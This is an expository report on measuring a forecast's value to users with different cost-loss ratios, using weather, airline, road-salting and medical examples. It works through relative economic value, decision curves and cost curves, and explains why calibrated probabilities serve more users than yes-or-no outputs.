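# Measuring the value of one model to many users with different stakes

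## Users with different stakes and the rule for acting on a forecast

The value of a forecast is the benefit people get by acting on it. This differs from its quality, which is how closely it matches what later happens. The Australian research centre CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use to anyone. Weather forecasters have studied the difference for about a century, because one forecast goes to many users and the same mistake harms some of them much more than others. The same is true of a medical test, a machine-learning classifier or a language model that many people consult.

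A user is a person or organisation that acts on the model's output and bears the consequences. The usual way to describe a user's stakes is the cost-loss model, which reduces them to a single number, the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss an unprotected user suffers if it happens.

### One snow forecast and two users

In December 2008, forecasters in central Pennsylvania predicted three to five inches of snow overnight. Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* describes the choice facing one institution there. Protecting itself against the snow would cost $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime pay. If it did nothing and snow blocked its roads and car parks, it would have to close and would lose more than $1 million.

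About one inch fell, and the forecaster felt he had failed. Grumm disagreed. He put the chance of more than three inches at roughly 40%, assuming all the precipitation fell as snow. For an institution with that much to lose, paying the overtime was sensible at that probability and would have been even at 4%.

Suppose a building contractor reads the same forecast. Snow would cost the contractor $10,000 in lost work, and spending $5,000 in advance would avoid the loss. At a 40% chance of snow, doing nothing costs $4,000 on average, which is less than $5,000. The contractor should therefore carry on as usual, even though the institution should do the opposite with the same forecast.

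### The action rule

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes the general case of a user who faces an adverse event. The user can either protect against the event at a cost C, or not protect and suffer a loss L if it happens.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect** | C | C |
| **Do not protect** | L | 0 |

A table like this is a simple loss function, a rule that gives the cost to a particular user of each combination of action and outcome. It assumes that protection prevents the entire loss. It also only makes sense if C is smaller than L, because otherwise protection would never save the user money.

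If the event has probability p, the rule for acting follows in three lines:

- Protecting costs C, whatever happens.
- Not protecting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it costs pL on average.
- Protecting is therefore cheaper when pL > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio, written α. Each user should protect when the probability p of the event exceeds their own α. When p = α, the choice makes no difference.

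If a forecast gives a 10% chance of a $100,000 loss, doing nothing costs $10,000 on average. A user with a ratio of 0.02 can protect against the loss for $2,000, saving $8,000 on average. A user with a ratio of 0.5 would have to pay $50,000 and would be $40,000 worse off on average. Across a hundred such forecasts, the user at 0.02 spends $200,000 on protection and avoids about ten losses, worth $1 million. This policy is right even though about ninety of the hundred payments turn out to be unnecessary.

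The ratio α also determines how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs L when protection would have cost C, so the extra expense is L − C. A miss is therefore (L − C)/C, or (1 − α)/α, times as bad as a false alarm. The two errors are equally bad at a ratio of 0.5, while a miss is 49 times as bad at 0.02.

Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, assumed that a forecaster who has to give a plain yes or no will predict whichever outcome is more likely, so "yes" means a probability above 0.5. By the rule above, that is the right threshold for a user whose ratio is 0.5, so the forecaster is in effect treating all users as if they had that ratio, even though their ratios differ.

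The rule minimises average expense over many occasions, so it suits users who can absorb a run of losses. Thompson noted that a user with limited capital may want to protect more often than the rule requires. Stephenson (2025) examines extreme total losses instead of average expense in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

### Hits, false alarms and calibration

Measuring what a forecast is worth to a user requires a record of its past performance. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, give a small record from a weather station on the M62 motorway in northern England. It covers the 77 nights in the winter of 1995/96 when the road surface cooled to 5°C or below. For each night, the Met Office, the British weather service, had forecast either frost or no frost on the road.

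| | Frost | No frost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frost forecast** | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| **No frost forecast** | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| **Total** | 33 | 44 | 77 |

The base rate (o) is the fraction of cases in which the event happens, here 33/77, or 0.43. The hit rate (H) is the fraction of events that the forecaster predicted, here 29/33, or 0.88. The false alarm rate (F) is the fraction of non-events that the forecaster wrongly predicted as events, here 6/44, or 0.14. It is easy to confuse F with the share of frost forecasts that proved wrong, which is 6/35, or 0.17. Thornes and Stephenson remark that the literature is not consistent about the name "false alarm rate".

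H and F are calculated from the columns, but a user who has just received a forecast needs the rows. Frost followed 29 of the 35 forecasts of frost, or 83%, and 4 of the 42 forecasts of no frost, or just under 10%. If the Met Office had issued probabilities of 83% and 10% instead of the words "frost" and "no frost", those probabilities would have been calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Meteorologists usually call this reliability.

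Thornes and Stephenson use a ratio of 0.125 for salting roads. Under the action rule, a highway authority with that ratio should salt after a forecast of frost, when the chance of frost is 83%, and leave the roads alone after a forecast of no frost, when the chance is 10%. The second decision is less certain because the 10% comes from only four frosts in 42 nights, and the true chance could well be above 12.5%. A user with a ratio of 0.02 should protect after either forecast, so the forecast doesn't change that user's decision.

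Without a forecast, an authority would have only the base rate to go on. Since that rate, 0.43, is well above 0.125, the authority would salt on all 77 nights. This is its no-model policy, the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting, chosen from the base rate alone. That policy is the natural baseline for judging a forecast, and relative economic value, the measure most weather studies use, measures savings against it.

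The rule depends on calibration, because it compares α with the actual chance of the event, which a stated probability may not match. Keith and Mason, in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, found this problem in a trial at three Australian airports. They asked forecasters for the probability, to the nearest 10%, that cloud and visibility would fall below the minimum at which aircraft must carry extra fuel. The Melbourne forecasters gave probabilities that were somewhat too high. By Keith and Mason's estimate, a stated 11.7% corresponded to a real chance of about 7%. A user with a ratio of 0.1 who took the stated figure at face value would protect when the expected saving was less than the cost. If past records exist, the correction is fairly simple. As Richardson explains, the forecaster can replace each stated probability with the frequency at which the event has followed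 it.

### Origins of the method

Systematic checking of forecasts began with an argument over a misleading score. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental tornado forecasts, more than 95% of which were correct. According to Murphy's history of the episode, critics soon pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would also be right nearly all the time, because tornadoes are so rare. Such forecasts would not help anyone in a tornado's path.

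Richardson traces the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on the effectiveness of weather warnings. It entered American meteorology through a 1952 paper by J. C. Thompson and a 1955 paper by Thompson and Glenn Brier. Glahn (2004) calls both papers landmarks. In *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, Carter (1972) credits the 1955 paper with showing that protecting whenever the forecast probability exceeds C/L gives the best long-run result. In 1977 Murphy used the model to compare the base rate alone, yes-or-no forecasts and probability forecasts.

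### Ratios of real users

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that real users do not all have similar stakes. If they did, examples with ratios of 0.02 and 0.5 would be of limited interest.

Keith and Mason used costs from the airline Qantas. For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, a false alarm meant carrying extra fuel unnecessarily, which cost $1,390, while a miss cost $10,535. The flight should therefore carry extra fuel when the chance of bad weather is above 11.7%. For a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, the threshold was 0.8%. If both aircraft were due in Melbourne at the same hour and the chance of bad weather was 5%, the Sydney flight should carry the extra fuel and the Singapore flight should not.

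The airport forecast was a single yes or no, so it could not suit both flights. Melbourne forecasters worried about the consequences of a miss and tended to predict bad weather once they thought it about 2% likely. That threshold was too low for the Singapore flight and too high for the Sydney one. Keith and Mason estimated that forecast errors cost the Singapore flight $231 on average at the forecasters' threshold, compared with $128 at the flight's own. In a later study, *An Experiment to Measure the Value of Statistical Probability Forecasts for Aerodromes*, Keith and Leyton worked out a separate threshold for each of 18 daily flights into three American airports.

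Richardson collected four more ratios from earlier work: Kolb and Rapp (1962) on raisin drying, Murphy (1977) on orchards, Leigh (1995) on fuel loading, and Thornes and Stephenson on roads. The table lists them with the others and shows how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm in each case.

| User | Cost-loss ratio | Miss relative to false alarm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution facing closure by snow | 0.004 | 249 | Grumm |
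| Sydney–Melbourne flight | 0.008 | 124 | Keith and Mason |
| Aircraft fuel loading | 0.01–0.12 | 99 to 7 | Richardson |
| Orchards | 0.02–0.05 | 49 to 19 | Richardson |
| Raisin drying | 0.03 | 32 | Richardson |
| Singapore–Melbourne flight | 0.117 | 8 | Keith and Mason |
| Road gritting | 0.125 | 7 | Richardson |

All of these ratios are low, but the highest is about thirty times the lowest. Richardson thinks low ratios are probably more common than high ones, partly on economic grounds and partly because of these few studies, but he also says that little is known about real costs and losses. Some of the figures are less reliable than they look. For the road ratio of 0.125, Thornes and Stephenson took an overall benefit-to-cost ratio of 8 to 1 for winter road maintenance, assumed that a night's salting costs £20,000, and calculated a loss of £160,000 from these rather than from recorded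 accounts. People may also calculate the ratio mostly in cases where protection is obviously cheap, which would make users look more alike in the published values than they are.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the ratios of a whole population of users. In 1972, Thompson needed the distribution of these ratios to estimate what better forecasts would be worth to the United States. He had no data on it, so he treated all ratios from near zero to near one as equally likely and equally important. He suspected that this was wrong for farming, where people adapt to their climate and ratios may bunch around the local base rate, but he could not check. *The economic value of weather forecasts*, a review of 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports, found that most studies still rely on theoretical models, and that estimates of benefit differ by orders of magnitude even within one part of an industry.

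Buyers of forecasts have often ignored these differences and asked for one number. At the time of Thornes and Stephenson's study, the official guidance for road forecasts in England required only that 86% of frost forecasts be correct on nights like the 77 in their table. The Met Office got 67 of those 77 right, or 87%, and passed. That percentage gives every error the same weight, but on Thornes and Stephenson's figures, the four missed frosts cost £640,000 and the six false alarms £120,000.

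*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (2025) compares machine-learning weather models with conventional numerical models on decisions in agriculture, civil protection and renewable energy, and examines how far good calibration translates into good decisions. The general question is whether any single score can measure how well one model serves all its users when one user should act at a probability of 0.4% and another should wait until it reaches 50%.

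## The relative economic value diagram

Relative economic value (V) measures the share of the possible benefit of forecasting that a user gets from a model. The calculation compares what the user would spend under four policies: always protecting, never protecting, following the model, and protecting only when the event will happen. Nobody can follow the last policy, but it sets the limit on what any forecast could save. Plotting V against the cost-loss ratio gives the model's value curve. The name "relative economic value" dates from at least 1998, when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) published the technical memorandum *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*.

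### The four expenses

Model A is an invented model that predicts an event that happens in 10% of cases. Its hit rate is 0.7 and its false alarm rate is 0.1. In 1,000 cases there are 100 events, of which model A predicts 70 and misses 30. It also raises 90 false alarms and correctly predicts no event in the other 810 cases. It is right 880 times, so its accuracy is 88%. A model that always predicted no event would be right 90% of the time.

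Suppose a user loses $100 when the event strikes without protection, and protection costs $10. The user's ratio is 0.1, and the four policies cost the following over the 1,000 cases:

- Always protecting costs 1,000 × $10 = $10,000.
- Never protecting costs 100 × $100 = $10,000.
- Following model A costs $1,600 for protection after 160 "yes" outputs, plus $3,000 for the 30 misses, which makes $4,600.
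- Perfect foresight costs 100 × $10 = $1,000.

The no-model policy costs $10,000 here, whether the user always protects or never does. Perfect foresight would save $9,000 of that and model A saves $5,400, so V is 5,400/9,000, or 0.60.

Now suppose two other users face the same $100 loss but pay $2 and $50 for protection.

| | Ratio 0.02 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always protect** | $2,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
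| **Never protect** | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Follow model A** | $3,320 | $4,600 | $11,000 |
| **Perfect foresight** | $200 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| **V** | −0.73 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

Both users would be better off without model A. The user at 0.02 should always protect. Following the model means dropping protection in 840 cases, which saves $1,680, but the event happens in 30 of those cases and costs $3,000. The user at 0.5 should never protect. Following the model means buying protection 160 times for $8,000, which prevents only $7,000 of losses. V is below zero for both users because acting on the model costs them more than the no-model policy.

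### The formula

We get a general formula by dividing each expense by the number of cases and by L. Protection then costs α and an unprotected event costs 1.

| Policy | Average expense per unit of loss |
|---|---|
| **Always protect** | α |
| **Never protect** | o |
| **No-model policy** | min(α, o) |
| **Follow the model** | α[oH + (1 − o)F] + o(1 − H) |
| **Perfect foresight** | oα |

In the formula for the expense of following the model, the square bracket is the fraction of cases in which the model gives a "yes" (hits plus false alarms). The user pays α in each of these cases. The remaining term is the fraction of cases that are misses, and each miss costs the user the full loss.

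V is the saving from the model divided by the saving from perfect foresight:

V = (min(α, o) − α[oH + (1 − o)F] − o(1 − H)) / (min(α, o) − oα)

Richardson gives the same expression with the terms in a different order. It depends on one number from the user (α), one from the event (o) and two from the model (H and F). Since H and F can vary independently, he concludes that a range of users cannot learn what they need to know from a single score.

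The formula is easier to understand if one treats users below and above the base rate separately. With a little algebra it becomes:

- V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × o/(1 − o) × (1 − α)/α, when α is at or below o
- V = H − F × (1 − o)/o × α/(1 − α), when α is at or above o

Without the model, a user below the base rate would always protect, so the model helps through its correct "no" predictions and hurts through its misses. A user above the base rate would never protect, so the model helps through its hits and hurts through its false alarms. Medical statisticians call the same pair of expressions "relative utility", as in *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes*.

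For model A at a ratio of 0.02, the first expression is 0.9 − 0.3 × 1/9 × 49, or −0.73. The 49 is there because a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm for this user. Halving model A's misses would therefore raise V to 0.08, while halving its false alarms would only raise it to −0.68. At a ratio of 0.5, reducing false alarms helps more. Halving them raises V from −0.20 to 0.25, while halving the misses only raises it to −0.05.

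### Why the curve peaks at the base rate

As α rises towards o, the factor (1 − α)/α shrinks, so misses count for less and V rises. Beyond o, the factor α/(1 − α) grows, so false alarms count for more and V falls. V therefore peaks at α = o, where both expressions reduce to H − F. For model A, the peak is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, a newsletter article about ECMWF's Ensemble Prediction System, explains why a forecast can add the most value at α = o. Always protecting and never protecting cost the same there, so knowing the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them. Near a ratio of 0 or 1, it is very hard for a forecast to improve on the default. A user at 0.001 can protect every time for almost nothing, and even an occasional miss will cost more than the forecasts save.

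Meteorologists knew H − F as a measure of skill, under the names Peirce score, Kuipers score and true skill statistic. Random and constant forecasts score zero on it. It equals the relative economic value of the forecasts to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and users with any other ratio get less value.

The base rate affects the position of the peak but not its height. If the event happened in 1% of cases and model A kept the same hit and false alarm rates, the peak would still be 0.60, but at a ratio of 0.01.

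The base rate depends on which cases one counts. It was 0.43 in the M62 record only because the record left out the warmer nights. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, analysed 48 million minutes of observations from South Korean expressways and found ice in only 1.5% of the minutes when the road surface was at or below freezing. The value curve of a warning system scored on those freezing minutes would peak at a ratio of 0.015. The ratio for road gritting, 0.125, is far from both this peak and the M62 peak of 0.43.

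### Which users a yes-or-no model can help

The newsletter article also plots the expenses themselves against the cost-loss ratio, which helps show where a model stops having value. On this plot, the expense of the no-model policy follows the diagonal from zero up to α = o, then stays level at o. The expense of following model A is a straight line that starts at 0.03, because misses cost that much even if protection is free, and has a slope of 0.16, because the model gives a "yes" in 16% of cases.

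Model A helps wherever its line is below that of the no-model policy. The lines cross twice:

- On the diagonal, α = 0.03 + 0.16α, which gives α = 0.03/0.84, or 0.036.
- On the level part, 0.1 = 0.03 + 0.16α, which gives α = 0.07/0.16, or 0.44.

These two numbers are also how often the event happens after each output. The event follows 30 of the 840 "no" outputs, or 3.6%, and 70 of the 160 "yes" outputs, or 44%. Any other yes-or-no model that does better than chance also has positive value only for users whose ratio lies between the event's frequency after a "no" and its frequency after a "yes".

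This follows from the action rule. A user with a ratio below 0.036 should protect even after a "no", because a 3.6% chance is still too high, while a user with a ratio above 0.44 shouldn't protect even after a "yes". Both should ignore the model, since its output doesn't change their best action. V is negative for them only if they follow the output anyway.

For the M62 forecasts, the two frequencies were just under 10% and 83%, so a highway authority with a ratio of 0.125 is barely inside the range. At Thornes and Stephenson's costs, salting on all 77 nights would have cost £1.54 million, following the forecasts £1.34 million, and perfect foresight £0.66 million. V is therefore 0.23, less than a third of the peak of 0.74. If the Met Office had missed two more frosts, following its forecasts would have cost more than salting every night.

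The distance between the two event frequencies is known as the Clayton skill score, and it is 0.40 for model A. In the version with a 1% base rate, the peak is just as high but the range runs only from 0.003 to 0.066, so a model with a high peak can still be useful to only a fairly narrow set of users.

### Value curves of real forecasts

Richardson plots a value curve for ECMWF forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours, made five days ahead for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Each forecast came from a single run of the weather model, so it was either a yes or a no. Users with a cost–loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from them.

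Given the rules above, these figures imply that it rained in about 30% of cases overall, in roughly 20% of cases after a "no" and in roughly 60% after a "yes". A 20% chance of rain after a "no" is too high for anyone with a lot to lose to go unprotected. The real users' ratios in the earlier table are all below 0.2, ranging from 0.004 for the institution facing closure to 0.125 for road gritting. With those ratios, users facing this event would have done better to protect every day than to follow the forecast.

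One weather model has a different value curve for each event it predicts. In the newsletter article, Richardson examined six-day forecasts of unusually high or low temperatures about 1.5 km above Europe in January and February 1998. The forecasts of all four events he defined had positive skill scores, but none was useful to users with a ratio above about 0.6. Forecasts of departures of at least 4°C from normal were useful to users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.5, while only the forecasts of larger departures had any value below 0.1. Larger departures are rarer, so their curves peak further to the left. A user could therefore benefit from one of these forecasts and lose by following another.

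The pattern is similar for recent AI models that issue a single forecast. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, tested Aardvark Weather, a neural network that predicts the weather directly from raw observations. They defined events as values in the top or bottom tenth for the location, so the base rate was about 0.1. One day ahead, Aardvark had positive value for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56. For strong winds at weather stations, the range was only 0.08 to 0.28, with a peak value of 0.23, and by day 7 the forecasts had no value for any user. The range widened when they modified the model to issue probabilities.

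### How to read the diagram

A value of 1 means that the user does as well as with perfect foresight, and 0 means the user does no better than with the no-model policy. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), which applies the method to forecasts of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, likewise interprets negative values as worse than relying on the base rate.

Many published diagrams can't show harm, though, so the absence of negative values doesn't mean that a model is safe to follow. Richardson's plots of the rain forecasts start at zero, so the curve disappears where V becomes negative. In other studies, the calculation itself rules out negative values. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a Google DeepMind model that issues probabilities. For each cost-loss ratio, the paper reports the V of whichever probability threshold worked best on the test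 data. The options include always protecting and never protecting, so the result can't fall below zero. The paper says this and describes the quantity as potential value, but a user who acts at the wrong threshold can still lose money.

The scale of the horizontal axis also matters. All the real ratios in the earlier table fall in the first eighth of a linear axis from 0 to 1, but they spread over about half of a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 1. Richardson uses both scales to draw the curve for forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of 0.02. On the linear axis, the curve is a narrow spike at the left edge and the forecasts look nearly useless. The logarithmic axis shows that they are worth a good deal to users with low ratios.

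The diagram can also show where users with low ratios get little value. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports values for ratios down to about 0.001. For rain, wind speed and a measure of pressure in the upper air, the AI models in that study provided little or no value at ratios below 0.01. The institution facing closure by snow is in that range, with a ratio of 0.004.

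Finally, V is a fraction, so it doesn't measure how much money or safety is at stake. Two users with a ratio of 0.1 both get a V of 0.60 from model A. If one stands to lose $1,000 and the other $10 million, the model saves the first $54 per case on average and the second $540,000.

Comparing V between users with different ratios can also mislead, because their possible savings differ. In the example with a $100 loss, the user with a ratio of 0.02 lost $1,320 by using model A, and the user with a ratio of 0.5 lost $1,000. Dividing these losses by the possible savings of $1,800 and $5,000 gives V of −0.73 and −0.20, which makes the harm to the first user look nearly four times as large.

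A percentage improvement in V is even harder to convert into money than V itself. Price and colleagues consider someone preparing for a tropical cyclone with a ratio of 0.01, and find that GenCast's value five days ahead is 106% higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast's V is therefore roughly double the ensemble's, but the ensemble's V could be 0.05 or 0.4, and the difference would matter a lot to the person preparing.

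### Decision curves and cost curves

Doctors and machine-learning researchers developed very similar diagrams. In medicine the usual one is the decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Its horizontal axis is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient should have treatment, which is equivalent to the cost-loss ratio. A threshold of 0.1 means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it is worth accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

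The vertical axis is net benefit:

Net benefit = oH − (1 − o)F × α/(1 − α)

Net benefit is the fraction of cases that are hits minus the fraction that are false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by how much they matter. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who also gave his name to the score H − F. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain that an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to correctly identifying one more patient in every hundred, with no additional false alarms.

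Decision curves come with two reference lines, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody. A model is useful only where its curve is above both. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a positive net benefit shows only that a model is better than treating nobody. Model A has a net benefit of 0.060 at a ratio of 0.1 and 0.068 at 0.02, but it does harm at 0.02 because treating everybody would achieve 0.082 there.

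Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, devised the machine-learning version. Their vertical axis is the expected cost of errors as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong, so lower is better. Their horizontal axis combines the base rate with the costs:

x = o(1 − α) / [o(1 − α) + (1 − o)α]

On these axes, a yes-or-no model is a straight line from F on the left to 1 − H on the right. Users with low ratios are on the right, the reverse of the value diagram, and the user with α = o is at the midpoint. The two no-model policies are the diagonals. Model A's line runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and crosses the diagonals at x = 0.125 and x = 0.75, which correspond to the ratios 0.44 and 0.036 found earlier.

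Because the base rate is part of the axis, one cost curve covers places where the event is more or less common, as long as H and F stay the same. Drummond and Holte wanted this because test data often have an artificial base rate. For example, one standard DNA data set has equal numbers of positive and negative cases, while the ratio in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20.

Millard and colleagues also describe a variant, the Brier curve, that keeps the cost-loss ratio on the horizontal axis. Its vertical axis shows Brier loss, which is twice the user's expense above perfect foresight, per unit of loss. The table shows how to convert each kind of curve to V. The subscript 0 marks the result of the no-model policy at the same cost-loss ratio.

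| Diagram | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Conversion to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value curve** | α | V | – |
| **Decision curve** | α, as threshold probability | Net benefit (NB) | (NB − NB₀)/(o − NB₀) |
| **Cost curve** | x, from base rate and costs | Normalised expected cost (y) | 1 − y/min(x, 1 − x) |
| **Brier curve** | α, as cost proportion | Brier loss (BL) | 1 − BL/BL₀ |

For a given user and event, all four diagrams rank models in the same order. But each diagram scales the results of different users differently, so the model with the best average along its curve can change from one diagram to another. Millard and colleagues warn against combining results across thresholds unless the costs built into the diagram match the real ones.

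Drummond and Holte found that without such a diagram, researchers can easily overlook a model that is worse than no model. They approximately repeated part of an earlier study of ways to train classifiers when one type of error costs more than the other. The study had compared the methods on a set of sonar data at cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. Drummond and Holte drew the cost curves for one of the methods and found that none of its classifiers was useful at 5:1 or 10:1, because putting every case in the same class would have had a lower cost.

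## Why probabilities serve more users than yes-or-no outputs

A yes-or-no output depends on a threshold, set by a person or a training procedure, for how likely an event must be before the model outputs "yes". Every user has to accept that threshold. If the model outputs a probability instead, each user can compare it with their own cost-loss ratio. The same model can then serve one user who should act when the probability reaches 2% and another who should wait until it reaches 60%.

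### One model with several thresholds

Model A helps only users with ratios between 0.036 and 0.44. Suppose it estimates a probability and outputs "yes" whenever the estimate is above 0.2. Model B is the same model without the yes-or-no step, so it outputs the estimate itself, which is one of five calibrated probabilities.

| Probability given | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 600 | 6 |
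| **10%** | 240 | 24 |
| **25%** | 100 | 25 |
| **60%** | 30 | 18 |
| **90%** | 30 | 27 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 100 |

With a threshold of 0.2, model B gives the same output as model A, with 70 hits and 90 false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 gives 45 hits and 15 false alarms, and a threshold of 0.8 gives 27 hits and 3 false alarms. The next table shows the relative economic value (V) of each version to five users. In the last row, each user protects when the probability exceeds their own ratio.

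| Threshold | Ratio 0.02 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | −0.73 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| **0.5** | −2.01 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **0.8** | −2.98 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **User's own ratio** | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

No single threshold is best for every user. On a value diagram with curves for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the 0.2 curve is highest up to a ratio of 0.25, the 0.5 curve is highest from there to 0.6, and the 0.8 curve is highest beyond that. The upper envelope follows the highest curve at each ratio, so it shows the value for users who can each choose the best of the three thresholds for themselves.

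The curves cross at probabilities that model B gives. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 lead to different actions only in the 100 cases at 25%, and protecting in those cases is worthwhile only for users with a ratio below 0.25, so their curves cross at 0.25. The curves for 0.5 and 0.8 cross at 0.6 for the same reason.

The envelope of the three curves is positive for ratios from 0.036 to 0.90, which excludes the user at 0.02, who needs a threshold below 0.2. With the full set of probabilities, this user protects whenever the model gives 10% or more. If the loss is $100 and protection costs $2, the user spends $800 on protection in 400 cases and loses $600 to six missed events. The total is $1,400, compared with $2,000 for always protecting. Model B has value for users with ratios from 0.01 to 0.90, the lowest and highest probabilities it gives.

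Model A harmed the users at 0.02 and 0.5, while model B harms nobody who acts at their own ratio. This is true of any calibrated model. When the probability is p, the user takes the cheaper action and so pays the smaller of α and p, per unit of loss. Always protecting would cost α in that case and never protecting would cost p on average, so the user never expects to pay more than under either fixed policy. Since the average of p over all cases is the base rate o, it follows that:

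average of min(α, p) ≤ min(α, o)

The right-hand side is the expense of the no-model policy, so V cannot fall below zero.

### Potential value and realised value

This guarantee depends on calibration. A user who compares the stated probability directly with the cost-loss ratio takes the forecast "at face value", as Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018) put it in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*. If the forecast is miscalibrated, that user will act at the wrong times. The right threshold is then the stated probability at which the event's actual frequency equals the user's cost-loss ratio. At Melbourne airport, a stated 11.7% corresponded to a real chance of about 7%, so a user with a ratio of 0.07 should have acted only when the stated probability reached 11.7%.

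A model that gives probabilities therefore has two value curves. One shows realised value, which is what users save if they act on the probabilities as given. The other shows potential value, which is what they could have saved with the threshold that turned out to be best for their ratio. The two are equal if the model is calibrated. Otherwise, potential value may be higher, and the difference is what users lose by not knowing how to correct the probabilities.

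Price and colleagues chose potential value for GenCast because they wanted to know what its forecasts would be worth after ideal recalibration. The measure is reasonable for comparing the information in two models, but it is a poorer guide for a user who sees only the raw probability. It also slightly overstates value, because it uses the same cases to choose the threshold and to score it. For rare events, a handful of cases may determine which threshold looks best.

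### Miscalibration near 0 and 1

Model C is the same as model B except that it is overconfident at both ends. It gives 0.1% where model B gives 1%, and 99% where model B gives 90%. The other three probabilities and the events are the same.

Users with ratios between 0.01 and 0.90 make the same decisions as before and get the same value, because 0.1% and 1% are both below their ratios, and 90% and 99% are both above them.

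The institution that faces closure by snow, with a ratio of 0.004, is outside that range. Suppose it uses each model for 1,000 forecasts, protection costs $4,000 each time, and each closure costs $1 million. With model B it always protects, because the model's lowest probability, 1%, is above the institution's ratio of 0.4%, and it spends $4 million. With model C it doesn't protect in the 600 cases where the probability is 0.1%. This saves $2.4 million in overtime, but the institution has to close six times and loses $6 million. Its total expense is $7.6 million, and V is −1.00.

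The harm is smaller at the other end. A user with a ratio of 0.95 should never buy protection based on model B's output. Model C leads this user to buy protection in 30 cases, which costs as much as 28.5 losses but prevents only 27, so V is −0.30.

The error at the low end is only 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly matter in the middle of the scale. If model B gave 60.9% instead of 60%, only users with ratios between 0.600 and 0.609 would act differently, and they would waste at most 1.5% of what they spent on protection. But the institution takes on an expected loss of $10,000 each time it saves $4,000.

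A plot of potential value would not show the problem, because models B and C have identical potential value curves. They sort the cases into the same five groups and so offer the same choice of thresholds. For the institution, potential value is zero with either model, but realised value is zero with model B and −1.00 with model C. Anyone checking whether a model is safe for low-ratio users needs to see its realised value, or at least check its calibration at very low probabilities.

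### Single forecasts against ensembles

Weather centres usually obtain probabilities by running a model many times with small variations, for example in the starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and the fraction of runs that predict an event is used as the event's probability. ECMWF has long issued both an ensemble and a single forecast, so researchers can compare the two on the same weather.

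*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) compares the value of an ensemble forecast and a single high-resolution forecast for rainfall of more than 5 mm in 24 hours over Europe in the summer of 2014. At four and six days ahead, the ensemble had more value at every cost-loss ratio. The single forecast had no value for users with low or high ratios, who would have done better using the base rate alone.

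Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* compared ECMWF's 50-member ensemble with its single control run for December 2021 to February 2022. The event was unusually warm air about 1.5 km above the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, forecast seven days ahead. As with the different event in the earlier winter, the ensemble gave more value to a wider range of users than the control run did.

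Both articles describe a rule of protecting when the ensemble's probability exceeds C/L. This gives what this report calls realised value, although both articles call it "potential economic value". The name alone therefore doesn't show whether a study reports potential or realised value. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues cite Richardson (2000), Wilks (2001) and Zhu and colleagues (2002) for value plots of this kind.

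Probabilities can come from a single forecast as well as from an ensemble. A forecaster can use the errors of past forecasts to put a probability distribution around today's, which meteorologists call "dressing" the forecast. Palmer and Richardson say that dressing improves the value of the single forecast, although the ensemble remains better several days ahead. One likely reason is that a distribution based on average past errors is about equally wide every day, while an ensemble can widen when the weather is harder to predict.

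These comparisons strongly support giving probabilities, but they don't separate the benefit of probabilities from other differences between the forecasts. An ensemble contains information from many runs, so it might be better than a single run even for a user who wanted only a yes or no.

### AI weather models

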